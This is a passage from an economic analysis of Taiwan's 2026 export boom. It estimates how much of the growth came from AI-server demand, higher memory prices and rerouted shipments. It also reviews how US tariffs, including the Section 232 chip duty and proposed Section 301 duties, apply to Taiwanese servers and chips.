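### What the server makers' sales add

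The assemblers' sales also support this, but less clearly. Hon Hai, the largest, had revenue of NT$10.23 trillion from January to November 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *AI仍強勁！ 鴻海累計1~11月營收破新台幣10兆大關* (2026). 三立新聞網's *雲端引擎停不下！鴻海11月營收1兆2,608億 AI拉貨增49%* (2026) reports that this was 41.44 percent more than a year earlier, and that November's revenue was up 49.33 percent.

Hon Hai also assembles iPhones, and all its product lines grew, so AI servers account for only part of the increase. Its revenue also includes goods made in China, India, Mexico and elsewhere that never pass through Taiwanese customs. The company's accounts are evidence of strong demand for servers, but they are of little use for estimating how many of those servers were shipped from Taiwan.

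In October, Hon Hai, Quanta and the cooling specialist Asia Vital Components all had record monthly revenue, according to 三立新聞網's *10月營收總盤點 這21檔豐收後市佳* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese investment adviser's review of company sales. Hon Hai's revenue was NT$1.305 trillion. Suppliers to the PC, smartphone and consumer electronics industries were generally doing worse, because more expensive memory and other parts had raised the price of their customers' products. A general boom in electronics would have increased revenue for both groups.

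### Smartphones, world growth and the other causes

Restocking before smartphone launches was one of the four causes the ministry named for August. Phone makers buy parts every summer for models that go on sale in the autumn, which helps explain why exports are higher in August than in February. Restocking can raise the growth rate from a year earlier only if phone makers restock more heavily than the year before.

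Judging by TSMC's revenue, smartphone restocking can explain little of the rise in Taiwan's exports. TSMC's revenue from everything outside high-performance computing, including phones, rose by only about $0.7 billion from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, while Taiwan's exports rose by about $76 billion. Even between the second and third quarters of 2026, when restocking should have had its largest effect, smartphones accounted for only about 13 percent of TSMC's revenue growth, compared with just over 80 percent for high-performance computing.

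Other suppliers may have gained more from new phones than TSMC did, and memory for phones became more expensive. But most phones are assembled outside Taiwan, so a surge in phone production should mainly raise Taiwan's chip exports. In September, when exports exceeded the top of the ministry's forecast by about $7 billion, ICT products contributed about twice as much to the growth as components did. Restocking probably had a small effect.

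Steady world growth can't explain much of the rise either. Taiwan's exports outside the two technology categories grew about 11 percent in the first nine months of 2026, partly because oil and metal prices rose. Even if world growth had also lifted technology exports by 11 percent, it would account for only 11 of the 46 percentage points of total growth. The ministry also said that AI investment was supporting the world economy, so world growth isn't fully separate from AI demand.

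The AI boom has also contributed to the shortages that pushed up prices, because data centers and phone makers compete for some of the same memory and components. Higher prices are therefore consistent with AI being the underlying cause of the export surge. A rush to ship goods before American tariffs would be a separate cause, since it would bring forward sales that buyers had already planned.

Besides AI demand, some of the growth in Taiwan's exports comes from Taiwanese companies moving production back to Taiwan, which is not among the ministry's four causes. Export orders in September were worth $114.21 billion, up 62.4 percent from a year earlier. The share that firms planned to make in Taiwan rose from 47.8 to 50.7 percent, so orders for production in Taiwan grew by about 72 percent. If the share had not risen, those orders would have been about $3.3 billion smaller. That is a tenth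 of the $33 billion rise in customs exports that month, although firms will have shipped many of the September orders later.

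## How much of the rise is higher prices?

Higher prices account for roughly two-fifths of the rise in Taiwan's exports from January to August 2026, and larger quantities account for the rest. In March most of the growth came from selling more goods, but in July and August most of it came from higher prices.

Growth in value combines the two like this:

growth in value = (1 + price growth) × (1 + quantity growth) − 1

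If prices had risen 15 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 44.2 percent rise in value would mean about 25 percent more goods (1.442 / 1.15 = 1.254). Subtracting 15 from 44.2 gives about 29, which is too high because the higher price also applies to the extra goods.

### What the official price index implies

Taiwan's statistics agency, the Directorate General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics (DGBAS), publishes a monthly export price index. In August 2026 the index was 23.05 percent higher in US dollars than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's inflation tops 2% threshold for 4th straight month* (2026). The value of exports rose 41.0 percent over the same period. Dividing 1.410 by 1.2305 shows that the quantity of exports grew by about 15 percent.

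News reports often quote the same index in Taiwan dollars. That version rose 30.64 percent in August because the Taiwan dollar had weakened. Comparing that rate with the growth in export values in US dollars would make quantity growth look like only 8 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for other months. The March figures come from ING (2026), a Dutch bank, and the October price figure comes from *通膨壓力未退！10月CPI連6月破2% 台幣貶值推升進口物價漲逾3成* by 黃 (2026). Part of the rise comes from charging higher prices on extra goods, and the last column splits that part evenly between price and quantity.

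| Month of 2026 | Growth in export value (percent) | Growth in export prices, US dollars (percent) | Implied growth in quantity (percent) | Share of the rise due to prices (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 61.8 | 12.7 | 44 | 25 |
| July | 32.9 | about 23 | about 8 | about 73 |
| August | 41.0 | 23.1 | 15 | 60 |
| October | 58.9 | 26.4 | 26 | 51 |

July's price growth in US dollars, about 23 percent, is an estimate. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's inflation stays above 2% for third straight month in July* gives only the rise in Taiwan dollars, a record 31.56 percent. The estimate adjusts for the US dollar being worth about 7 percent more in Taiwan dollars than a year earlier, judging by TSMC's third-quarter accounts.

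Higher export prices accounted for only about a quarter of export growth in March, though ING may well be right that they were a major reason why exports beat forecasts that month. By July their share had risen to nearly three-quarters, as quantity growth slowed sharply. Quantity growth recovered in the autumn, much as exports of ICT products did when shipments caught up with orders.

An estimate for January to August also requires price growth for the other months. January and February were no higher than March's 12.7 percent, which was the highest rate since 2022. April to June probably fell between the March and July rates, because import prices in US dollars rose faster over that period. Focus Taiwan reported that import price growth increased from 8.5 percent in March to 15.4 percent in June, and it reached 20.45 percent in August.

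If prices in the missing months grew at the lowest plausible rates (zero in January and February, and 12.7 percent from April to June), prices over the eight months rose about 12 percent and quantities about 28 percent. At the highest plausible rates, prices rose about 19 percent and quantities about 21 percent. The middle of the range is about 16 percent for prices and 24 percent for quantities. On that estimate, higher prices accounted for about $70 billion of the $176 billion increase in exports, with a range of about $55 billion to $85 billion.

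### Dearer goods or better goods?

The average price of an export can rise because buyers pay more for the same memory chip, or because they switch to a more capable product, such as a more advanced chip or a larger server. Taiwan's exports have clearly also shifted toward more capable products. TSMC's newest generation, its 2-nanometer chips, already brought in 8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and each new AI rack has cost more than the one before.

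A price index is meant to measure only the first effect. For Singapore's export price index, a typical example, statisticians pick a set of goods, ask major exporters what they charge for them at the port, and keep each good's weight fixed at its 2023 share of exports, according to SingStat, the national statistics office. Taiwan's DGBAS also surveys firms every month, according to the Kaohsiung City Government's list of official surveys, though its weights and rules may differ from Singapore's.

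Suppose a firm sells 100 server racks at $3 million each. A year later it charges $3.15 million for the same rack, but nearly all its customers choose a new model at $4.2 million, and it again sells about 100 racks. The average price has risen about 40 percent, but the price index rises only 5 percent because it tracks the price of the same rack. After adjusting for that 5 percent, the remaining increase of about 33 percent counts as growth in quantity, even though the firm sold no more racks.

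The estimated 24 percent increase in goods therefore includes improvements in their quality. Taiwan didn't necessarily ship 24 percent more chips and servers, and the number of racks could have grown much more slowly.

The method is harder to apply when the old model is no longer sold, because statisticians then have to judge how much of the new model's higher price reflects better performance. They have to do this often for AI hardware, which changes about once a year. Attributing too little of the price difference to quality makes the price index rise too fast and understates quantity growth, while attributing too much has the opposite effect.

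Fixed weights are another source of error. An index whose weights date from before the AI boom gives servers less weight than their share of today's exports. If memory chips have risen in price much faster than servers, as seems likely, such an index would overstate how much the prices of Taiwan's current exports have risen.

### Why prices rose

Oil and metals explain very little of the 23 percent rise in export prices. In August 2025, mineral products made up about 2 percent of Taiwan's exports and base metals about 4 percent. Even if higher prices caused all the growth in both categories over the following year, they would account for only about 2 of the 23 percentage points.

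Most of the rest must come from electronics. *8月物價指數漲2.04％ 外食費連3月升破3％* (卡優新聞網, 2026), which reports DGBAS's August figures, names higher prices for electronic components as the main reason export prices rose. The finance ministry also credited May's record exports partly to rising electronics prices, according to *Taiwan exports hit record high as AI servers and chip price hikes* (Chuang, 2026). For August, the ministry listed shortages that raised prices among four causes.

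Prices have risen most for memory chips. DRAM is the working memory in computers and phones, and flash is the memory that keeps data when the power is off, as in solid-state drives. In July 2026, export prices of South Korean DRAM were 270.3 percent higher than a year earlier, and flash prices were 248.1 percent higher, according to Bank of Korea data reported by Financial News (2026). DRAM therefore cost about 3.7 times as much as a year earlier, and flash about 3.5 times as much. The increases are probably measured in Korean won, but currency movements are small by comparison. Because the Bank of Korea tracks what Korean exporters charge, the figures should be a fair guide to the contract prices that large buyers pay.

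AI data centers are a large part of the reason memory prices have risen. They need high-bandwidth memory beside each processor, ordinary DRAM elsewhere in the server and flash for storage. High-bandwidth memory also uses considerably more silicon than the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so when manufacturers switch production lines to it, they make less memory overall. A new memory factory takes years to build, and in the meantime server, phone and laptop makers bid against each other for the limited supply. AI demand began to raise memory prices in the second half of 2025, according to a DGBAS official quoted by Focus Taiwan.

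Memory is in short supply, and so is TSMC's capacity for advanced chips. Shortages usually let suppliers raise prices, but the official price figures don't show how much of the rise in Taiwan's export prices comes from TSMC.

Taiwan also imports a lot of memory, which limits its gain from higher memory prices. In October, import prices for machinery, electrical equipment and their parts rose 31.7 percent in US dollars, which 卡優新聞網's *10月物價年增率2.33％ 外食費連5月漲逾3％* (2026) links to AI demand for memory and other components. If a Taiwanese server maker pays $100,000 more for Korean memory and adds the same amount to its customer's bill, the value of Taiwan's exports rises by $100,000 but the firm makes no extra profit.

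Across all goods, import prices rose 26.72 percent in October, slightly more than the 26.38 percent for exports. Oil accounts for part of the increase in import prices, since prices of imported mineral products rose 58.35 percent. In March, when oil imports were still cheaper than a year earlier, export prices were rising about 4 percentage points faster than import prices.

### Do other figures agree?

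Industrial production can be used to check the official figure for export price growth, because it aims to measure how much factories make rather than what they charge. It rose more than 23 percent in August, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's industrial production hits new high in August on strong AI demand* (2026). If the quantity of exports had grown as much, a 41 percent rise in their value would imply that prices rose about 15 percent, well below the official 23 percent.

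The June figures give almost the same result. Industrial production rose 22.95 percent (Focus Taiwan's *Industrial production hits new high in June on strong AI demand*) and the value of exports rose 40.3 percent, which implies that prices rose about 14 percent.

The gap could mean that the export price index overstates price growth, but there are other explanations. Industrial production includes goods for the home market and leaves out foreign goods that only pass through Taiwan. It also counts goods when factories make them, not when they ship. Servers built in August and exported in September would raise production in August but not exports that month, and the jump in ICT exports in September suggests there were many. The production figures are probably better evidence that quantities grew substantially than of how much they grew.

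In the first five months of 2026, unit values of Hong Kong's imports from Taiwan rose 9.1 percent and volume fell 3.8 percent, according to the Hong Kong government. A unit value is the value of a group of goods divided by their quantity, so it rises when buyers pay more for the same goods or switch to better ones.

The two Hong Kong figures imply that the value of its imports from Taiwan rose only about 5 percent, while Taiwan's total exports grew by nearly half over the same months. Most of the export growth therefore went elsewhere, so the Hong Kong data don't show that Taiwan shipped less to the world. They are more useful for the direction of prices. In May alone, unit values of Taiwanese goods rose 16.5 percent, far above the five-month average, which fits the acceleration in Taiwan's own index. Volume also turned up in May, rising 3.1 percent.

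Comparing Taiwan with South Korea is the best test of whether memory explains the price rise. South Korea is the largest producer of memory chips, while Taiwan's chip exports are mostly processors and other logic chips. If memory is the main cause, South Korea's export prices should have risen faster than Taiwan's, and they rose much faster, as 홍 reports in *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓* (2026).

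| October 2026, growth from a year earlier (percent) | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Value of exports | 58.9 | 107.6 |
| Export prices | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| Quantity of exports | about 26 | 43.9 |
| Export prices relative to import prices | about 0 | 21.3 |

The Korean price figure is in the currencies of the sales contracts, which removes the effect of changes in the won's exchange rate. The largest practical difference between the two countries is in the last row. Each unit of South Korea's exports could buy about a fifth more imports than a year earlier, despite higher oil prices, while each unit of Taiwan's could buy no more than before.

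South Korea's total exports rose 100.2 percent in November to $121.64 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chip exports rose 264.9 percent to $62.98 billion and accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Prices were only part of this, because export quantity was also growing. It rose 43.9 percent in October, a record for South Korea, and the growth included chipmaking machines, transformers and data center batteries as well as chips. The comparison supports the view that memory is a major cause of Taiwan's price growth, but it doesn't show how much of that growth memory explains.

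### What if memory prices fall?

Taiwan's export growth would slow even if prices only stopped rising. If export prices stayed at their October 2026 level for a year, they would add nothing to year-on-year growth by October 2027, and exports would grow only as fast as quantities. At October's pace, that would be 26 percent instead of 59. Some slowing will come anyway, because memory prices began climbing in the second half of 2025, so later months of 2026 compare with a higher base.

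A fall in memory prices would directly reduce the value of exports, by an amount that depends on how much memory they contain. Customs categories don't show how much that is, because some memory is exported as chips, some in solid-state drives and some inside servers, but the price index gives a rough upper limit.

Suppose memory prices had risen 250 percent and caused all of August's price growth that oil and metals can't explain, about 21 points. Memory would then have made up about 8 percent of the value of exports a year earlier, and a little under a quarter at the new prices. If memory prices halved, exports would lose about 12 percent of their value, or nearly $12 billion a month at October's level. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because other components have also become more expensive and account for some of the 21 points.

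The trade surplus would fall much less than exports, since Taiwan's bill for imported memory would fall at the same time. Cheaper memory would also help the firms that the shortage has hurt. Computers and related equipment cost Taiwanese consumers 9.51 percent more in October than a year earlier, mainly because of memory, and lower prices might persuade some people who have been waiting to buy laptops and phones. Companies that make memory in Taiwan or hold large stocks of it are the most exposed.

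There is no sign that prices had begun to fall by the end of November. South Korean chip export prices rose 3.7 percent from September to October, and November's chip exports were the highest on record, which Xinhua attributes to higher prices and soaring demand. But the November figure measures value, so larger shipments could hide a small drop in prices. DGBAS will publish Taiwan's November price indices on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Producer Prices Jump 19.66% as Central Bank Confirms Intervention* (2026), and the finance ministry will release November's export figures the next day.

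## Where do the goods go, and what have US tariffs changed?

The United States is Taiwan's largest export market. It took 31.7 percent of Taiwan's exports in January to October 2026, its highest share in 36 years, while China and Hong Kong took 23.8 percent, their lowest in 27 years. According to 何, Beatrice Tsai of the finance ministry attributes the shift to companies rearranging their supply chains amid US-China trade tension, and to demand for AI and other new technologies. Exports to China and Hong Kong still rose 42.9 percent in October, but exports to other places rose faster.

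The ten-month shares can also be used to estimate exports for January to August. A 31.7 percent share of $758.29 billion is about $240 billion. Subtracting September ($27.46 billion) and October ($32.93 billion) leaves about $180 billion, or 31 percent of exports in those eight months. The same method gives about $139 billion, or 24 percent, for China and Hong Kong.

Taiwan News reported exports to the United States of $117.17 billion in the first eight months of 2025, so they grew by about 54 percent, or $63 billion, in the same months of 2026. That is a little over a third of the $176 billion increase in all exports. If demand from American cloud companies is driving most of the boom, much of what they buy must go from Taiwan to other countries first.

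The August figures show where some of the goods went. The values and growth rates for the five main markets come from Focus Taiwan, and the last row before the total covers the remaining exports.

| Destination, August 2026 | Exports (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) | Added (billion US dollars) | Share of exports (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.67 | 20.7 | 4.1 | 28.7 |
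| China and Hong Kong | 21.15 | 39.3 | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN countries) | 15.13 | 42.2 | 4.5 | 18.4 |
| Europe | 4.45 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Japan | 3.66 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| All other countries | 14.34 | about 107 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| **Total** | **82.40** | **41.0** | **24.0** | **100** |

The countries outside the five main markets together added more to Taiwan's export growth than any one of those markets did. Exports to Mexico and to Australia each more than tripled. Exports to South Korea, also in this group, grew more slowly than the group's average, rising 44.6 percent according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026).

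### Do the goods stay where Taiwan sends them?

The destination in the trade figures is the country the exporter ships to, which may not be where the goods are used. Suppose TSMC makes a processor that a contractor tests in Malaysia, a server maker installs in Mexico and a cloud company runs in Virginia. Taiwan's customs records an export to Malaysia and nothing to the United States.

Mexico is the clearest example of an indirect route to the United States. Several Taiwanese firms assemble servers there, mostly for American customers, and Mexico has far fewer AI data centers than the United States. Most of the extra hardware sent to Mexico in August was therefore probably bound for the United States. This is an inference, because the ministry gave no reason for the increase and no breakdown by product. But it suggests that direct exports to the United States grew slowly that month (20.7 percent)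 partly because some goods went through Mexico instead.

Exports to Southeast Asia are harder to explain. In September, they rose 93.4 percent from a year earlier to a record $18.88 billion, according to 黃. A low base explains little of this, since they were also a quarter higher than in August 2026. Some of the goods were chips for the testing and packaging plants in Malaysia. The Malaysian bank MBSB says in a note cited by Business Today that demand for intermediate goods from Taiwan and China drives Malaysia's exports.

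The extra goods that went to Southeast Asia were probably not all chips, though. Taiwan's exports of ICT products rose by $19.9 billion in September, while its exports of all kinds to the United States rose by only $14.1 billion. At least $5.8 billion of the extra ICT products must therefore have gone elsewhere. Southeast Asia, which took $9.1 billion more goods than a year earlier, is the most likely destination for much of this. The products may have been boards for assembly plants that supply American buyers, or complete servers that will stay in the region, in data centers in Malaysia and Singapore.

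US import data give the best evidence on final use. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a customs group that includes many servers, in the first half of 2026. Taiwan's exports of all goods to the United States in the same period came to about $133 billion. Even if all of those exports had been processing units, about $10 billion of the US imports would have had to come from other countries. If four-fifths had been, the figure would be about $37 billion. Many of the machines from other countries presumably contained Taiwanese chips and boards, but the import total doesn't show how many.

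### Why did growth in exports to the US swing so much?

Exports to the United States grew 25.2 percent in July, 20.7 percent in August and 106.2 percent in September from a year earlier. Most of this swing comes from changes in the 2025 values used for comparison. The 2025 values in the table are calculated from the 2026 values and growth rates.

| Month | Exports to the US, 2025 (billion US dollars) | Exports to the US, 2026 (billion US dollars) | Growth (percent) |
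|---|---|---|---|
| July | 18.6 | 23.24 | 25.2 |
| August | 19.6 | 23.67 | 20.7 |
| September | 13.3 | 27.46 | 106.2 |
| October | 21.1 | 32.93 | 55.9 |

Exports to the United States fell by about $6.3 billion between August and September 2025. Taiwan's total exports fell by only $4.2 billion, because exports to other markets rose by about $2.1 billion. If exports to the United States had stayed at their August 2025 level, growth in September 2026 would have been about 40 percent.

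Exports to the United States grew about 44 percent in the third quarter, almost exactly the rate for all exports, but July's growth was the slowest in 18 months. Tsai attributed the July slowdown to a fall in exports of computer peripherals and components. That fall is consistent with strong demand for finished servers. It could also reflect a shift of parts toward Mexican factories, although Tsai didn't say so.

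### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

On 7 August 2025 the United States began charging a 20 percent "reciprocal" tariff on goods from Taiwan under an economic emergency law. It had already exempted most computers, servers and chips in April. Asia Business Daily's *August Exports Surge 34.1% Year-on-Year* cites Bloomberg's explanation that a large part of Taiwan's main exports, such as semiconductors, did not yet face the tariffs.

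An agreement in early 2026 lowered the US tariff rate on many Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. In return, Taiwan promised to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and to buy more American energy, aircraft, engines and power equipment through 2029. It will also provide guarantees to support up to $250 billion of credit for additional investment by Taiwanese companies. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reports that the broader trade agreement, dated February, was still pending when the US cut duties on some Taiwanese goods on 28 May.

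By then, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Learning Resources* that the emergency law does not authorize tariffs, which removed the legal basis for both the 20 percent and the 15 percent rates. The government replaced them with a 10 percent duty on imports from all countries, on top of normal duties, under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a duty for only 150 days, so this one was due to end on 24 July. The US Court of International Trade ruled the duty unlawful on 7 May, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency.

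The next duty falls under Section 301 of the same act, which lets the government retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. Since 24 July, certain goods from Taiwan have faced a 10 percent duty because the United States accuses 60 economies of failing to keep out goods made with forced labor, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research saw an advantage for Taiwan because competitors face higher rates, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026).

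The tariff cut from 20 to 15 percent is unlikely to be the main reason exports to the United States grew 124 percent in March, though *Taiwan Exports Soar to Record High* (Coloma, 2026) notes that the growth followed the cut. Servers had been exempt from the 20 percent rate, so the cut made no difference to them, yet total exports of ICT products rose 134.5 percent that month. Exports of machinery, which stood to gain from the cut, rose only 16.3 percent. The 15 percent rate also no longer applied by March, because the 150-day duty must have begun in late February.

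### What applies to servers and chips in December 2026?

AI servers from Taiwan that go into American data centers are largely free of the special tariffs. The main duty aimed at such servers is a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them, which took effect on 15 January 2026. The US imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds.

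The chip duty applies only to computers and parts under three tariff codes, and only if their logic chips fall within set limits for performance and memory bandwidth. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips subject to the duty. There are seven exceptions based on how the buyer will use the product, including ones for research, repairs, consumer electronics and, most importantly, data centers in the United States.

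Importers cannot reclaim the duty if they re-export the goods, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. An importer therefore pays the 25 percent duty on a covered processor shipped through the United States to a buyer in a third country, but not on the same processor if it goes to a data center in Texas.

On 25 November the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) proposed another Section 301 duty on 14 economies it accuses of keeping more factory capacity than demand justifies. The draft ceiling is 15 percent for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, 18 percent for Malaysia and Thailand, and 35 percent for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). Taiwan's ceiling includes the normal duty, so the new duty would add at most 10 percentage points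 for a product already taxed at 5 percent.

The draft tariff exemptions for Taiwan cover almost all computers, including servers and laptops, as well as circuit boards, network switches, chips and smartphones (羅, 2026, *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft.

| Goods from Taiwan | 25 percent chip duty (in force) | Excess-capacity duty (proposed) |
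|---|---|---|
| AI servers and processor boards for US data centers | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same goods for uses without an exception | 25 percent, if their chips are within the limits | Exempt |
| Memory chips and most other chips | Not covered | Exempt |
| Power supplies, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately | Not covered | Up to 15 percent |

The forced-labor duty also applies now, but only to certain goods. Servers and chips were exempt from the 2025 tariff and are exempt in the November draft, so they are probably exempt from the forced-labor duty too. A separate 15 percent duty on polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers and solar cells, was due to start on 4 December. According to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, Taiwan's cabinet expected little effect on the solar industry and pointed to exemptions for chip-related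 firms that invest in the United States.

The November draft would slightly favor assembly outside the United States, even though the policy is meant to bring factories home. A complete rack from Taiwan would enter free of the new duty, while a firm that assembles racks in Texas would pay it on Taiwanese power supplies and cooling parts. If a $3 million rack needed $150,000 of such parts, a 15 percent duty would come to $22,500, or less than 1 percent of the rack's price.

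The data center exception to the chip duty matters much more, because without it a covered $3 million rack could cost an American buyer another $750,000. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government review of the exception was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

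The November proposal is not final either. USTR is taking written comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin hearings on 25 January. Its alternative plan would raise the ceiling for Taiwan to 25 percent.

### How much of the growth was front-loading?

Front-loading, or shipping goods early to beat a tariff, probably explains very little of the 44.2 percent rise. It mattered more in 2025. In July, foreign buyers hurried to place orders before the August tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports hit new high in July* (2025). By September 2025, Tsai said front-loading was subsiding and AI demand was exceeding expectations, Asia Business Daily reported.

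The monthly figures mostly support Tsai. Exports to the United States set a record in August 2025, although the tariff took effect on the 7th and exports should have dropped immediately if early shipping had been the main cause of the surge. They fell by about a third in September, perhaps because buyers had ordered early, but recovered fully in October. The exemption for chips and servers doesn't rule out early shipping, because President Trump was also threatening a separate tariff on semiconductors, which gave buyers of exempt goods a reason to hurry too.

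Front-loading in 2025 would lower the growth rates for 2026 by raising the 2025 level they are measured against. If $2 billion of the goods sent to the United States in July 2025 were early orders, excluding them from the 2025 figure would raise growth in July 2026 from 25 percent to about 40 percent.

Buyers also had reasons to hurry in 2026. The 10 percent duty was due to expire in July, with no certainty about what would follow, and the data center exception was under review. But exports to the United States grew slowly in July and faster in September, after the new duty had begun. A rush to beat the duty would have produced the opposite pattern. Shortages of chips and memory also limited suppliers' ability to ship servers early.

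Early shipping raises the January to August total only if the goods would otherwise have left after August. If that was true of a tenth of July's and August's exports to the United States, those goods would be worth about $4.7 billion, less than 3 percent of the $176 billion increase. The case for some early shipping is stronger in September and October. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* described a report that the government might scrap the data center exception, and some buyers may have moved orders forward in response.

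### The US trade deficit with Taiwan

In September 2025, Taiwan's finance ministry expected the island's trade surplus with the United States to reach $100 billion that year. The 2026 surplus is almost certainly much larger. Exports to the United States from January to October were about $89 billion higher than a year earlier. Imports from the United States would have had to rise by the same amount to keep the surplus from widening. That would have been half of the growth in Taiwan's total imports. In August, imports from the United States rose 35.9 percent, more slowly than total imports.

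A large surplus is itself a ground for tariffs under the excess-capacity investigation. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), the March notice that opened the case, treats idle factories and large or persistent surpluses as evidence of excess capacity. It also counts goods that reach the United States "indirectly through third countries", so sending more parts through Mexico would not resolve the complaint.

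In November, USTR based its finding on weak labor protection and government support for manufacturing, including state-led research, industrial clusters and financing. It did not rely on idle factories, which are hardly the problem in Taiwan's chip industry, where companies cannot keep up with orders. 張 (2026), in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*, reports that USTR considers the effects especially evident in electronics, semiconductors and telecommunications. But the draft duty exempts most of what Taiwan sells in those fields, so it would do little to shrink the deficit.

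The proposed tariff may be more useful to Washington as leverage. The 15 percent ceiling takes the trade agreement into account, and the 25 percent alternative gives Taiwan a reason to keep its promises on investment and purchases. Taiwan's cabinet said it was confident that the agreement would hold, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gundermann (2026) argues that the 14 proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity.

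## How much of the export value is earned in Taiwan?

Taiwan probably earned between a third and a half of the $176 billion rise in its exports, or about $60 billion to $90 billion. Foreign suppliers and chip designers earned the rest. The range is an estimate because customs declarations list a product's full price without showing who earned each part.

Economists call the part of an export's value that is earned in Taiwan its domestic value added. It is the export's value minus the imported materials, parts and services used to produce it, including those imported by the exporter's Taiwanese suppliers. It covers wages, profits, some taxes and the wear on machinery in Taiwan. Profits made in Taiwan count in full, even if the shareholders live abroad.

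### A chip and a server

Chipmakers keep a much larger share of their revenue as profit than server assemblers do. TSMC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$763 billion, or 51 percent of its revenue of about NT$1.49 trillion. Hon Hai's net profit of NT$77.5 billion was about 3 percent of its average quarterly revenue that year. Value added is larger than profit because it includes wages and depreciation, and both firms earn part of their profit abroad, but adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

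Taiwan earns more from a server assembled there than the assembler's thin profit, because TSMC usually made the processors inside it. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a rack sells for $3 million, of which $1.3 million goes to the American chip designer and $0.8 million to foreign suppliers of memory and other inputs. Taiwan earns $0.9 million, or 30 percent. If TSMC instead shipped the bare processors abroad for $0.5 million, after using $0.1 million of imported materials, Taiwan would earn 80 percent of the export but only $0.4 million. Assembling racks at home can therefore raise Taiwan's income while lowering the share of each export dollar it keeps.

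ICT products rose from 29.4 percent of Taiwan's exports in the year to March 2025 to 42.4 percent between April 2025 and May 2026, while electronic components fell from 37.1 to 34.2 percent, according to the central bank's *美國「川普解放日」滿一週年之回顧與後續發展* (2026), a review of trade since the American tariffs of April 2025.

This shift has probably lowered the average share earned in Taiwan, but perhaps not by much. *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元* (黃, 2026) reports that manufacturing grew 21.39 percent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026. That figure measures growth in the value added by factories in Taiwan, and it almost matches the 21.65 percent growth in real exports of goods and services. If the foreign content of exports had risen sharply over the year, manufacturing should have grown much more slowly than exports.

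### What the trade surplus shows

Taiwan's trade surplus grew from about $87 billion in the first eight months of 2025 to $137 billion in the same period of 2026. Imports rose by about $126 billion, equal to 71 percent of the rise in exports. With September and October included, the ratio is about 72 percent.

Taiwan would have earned the remaining 29 percent if every extra import had gone into an export and exports had no other foreign content, but neither condition holds. The August figures from 卡優新聞網 show that some imports have little to do with exports.

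| Imports by use, August 2026 | Value (billion US dollars) | Growth from a year earlier (percent) | Added (billion US dollars) | Notable increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials and parts | 40.84 | 46.4 | 12.94 | Electronic components (8.25), mineral products (1.69) |
| Capital equipment | 13.06 | 41.6 | 3.84 | ICT equipment |
| Consumer goods | 5.57 | 40.5 | 1.60 | Solid-state drives (1.21) |
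| **All imports** | **60.1** | **44.3** | **18.45** | |

Exports rose by $23.97 billion that month. Imports of raw materials and parts, excluding mineral products (mostly fuel), rose by $11.25 billion, or 47 percent of the increase in exports. Some of the imported capital equipment and most of the imported solid-state drives may also have gone into exported servers. Including all of both categories brings the increase in imports to $16.3 billion, or 68 percent of the increase in exports. On these assumptions, Taiwan earned between about a third and a half of the increase in exports.

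Chipmaking machines are the clearest reason not to subtract all imports from exports. A machine that arrives in August may make chips for a decade, so subtracting its whole price from that month's exports would greatly understate what Taiwan earned.

But subtracting imports from exports can overstate Taiwan's share of the export value, because the price of exported servers includes American designers' profits, which often aren't recorded as imports. The more of the boom that consists of these servers, the closer Taiwan's share probably is to a third.

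The customs surplus also leaves out income from triangular trade, in which a Taiwanese company buys goods in one foreign country and sells them in another. The goods never pass through Taiwanese customs, but the company's margin is Taiwanese income. This trade did well in the third quarter, according to 卡優新聞網's *前3季經濟成長14.22％ 近半世紀來最佳紀錄* (2026).

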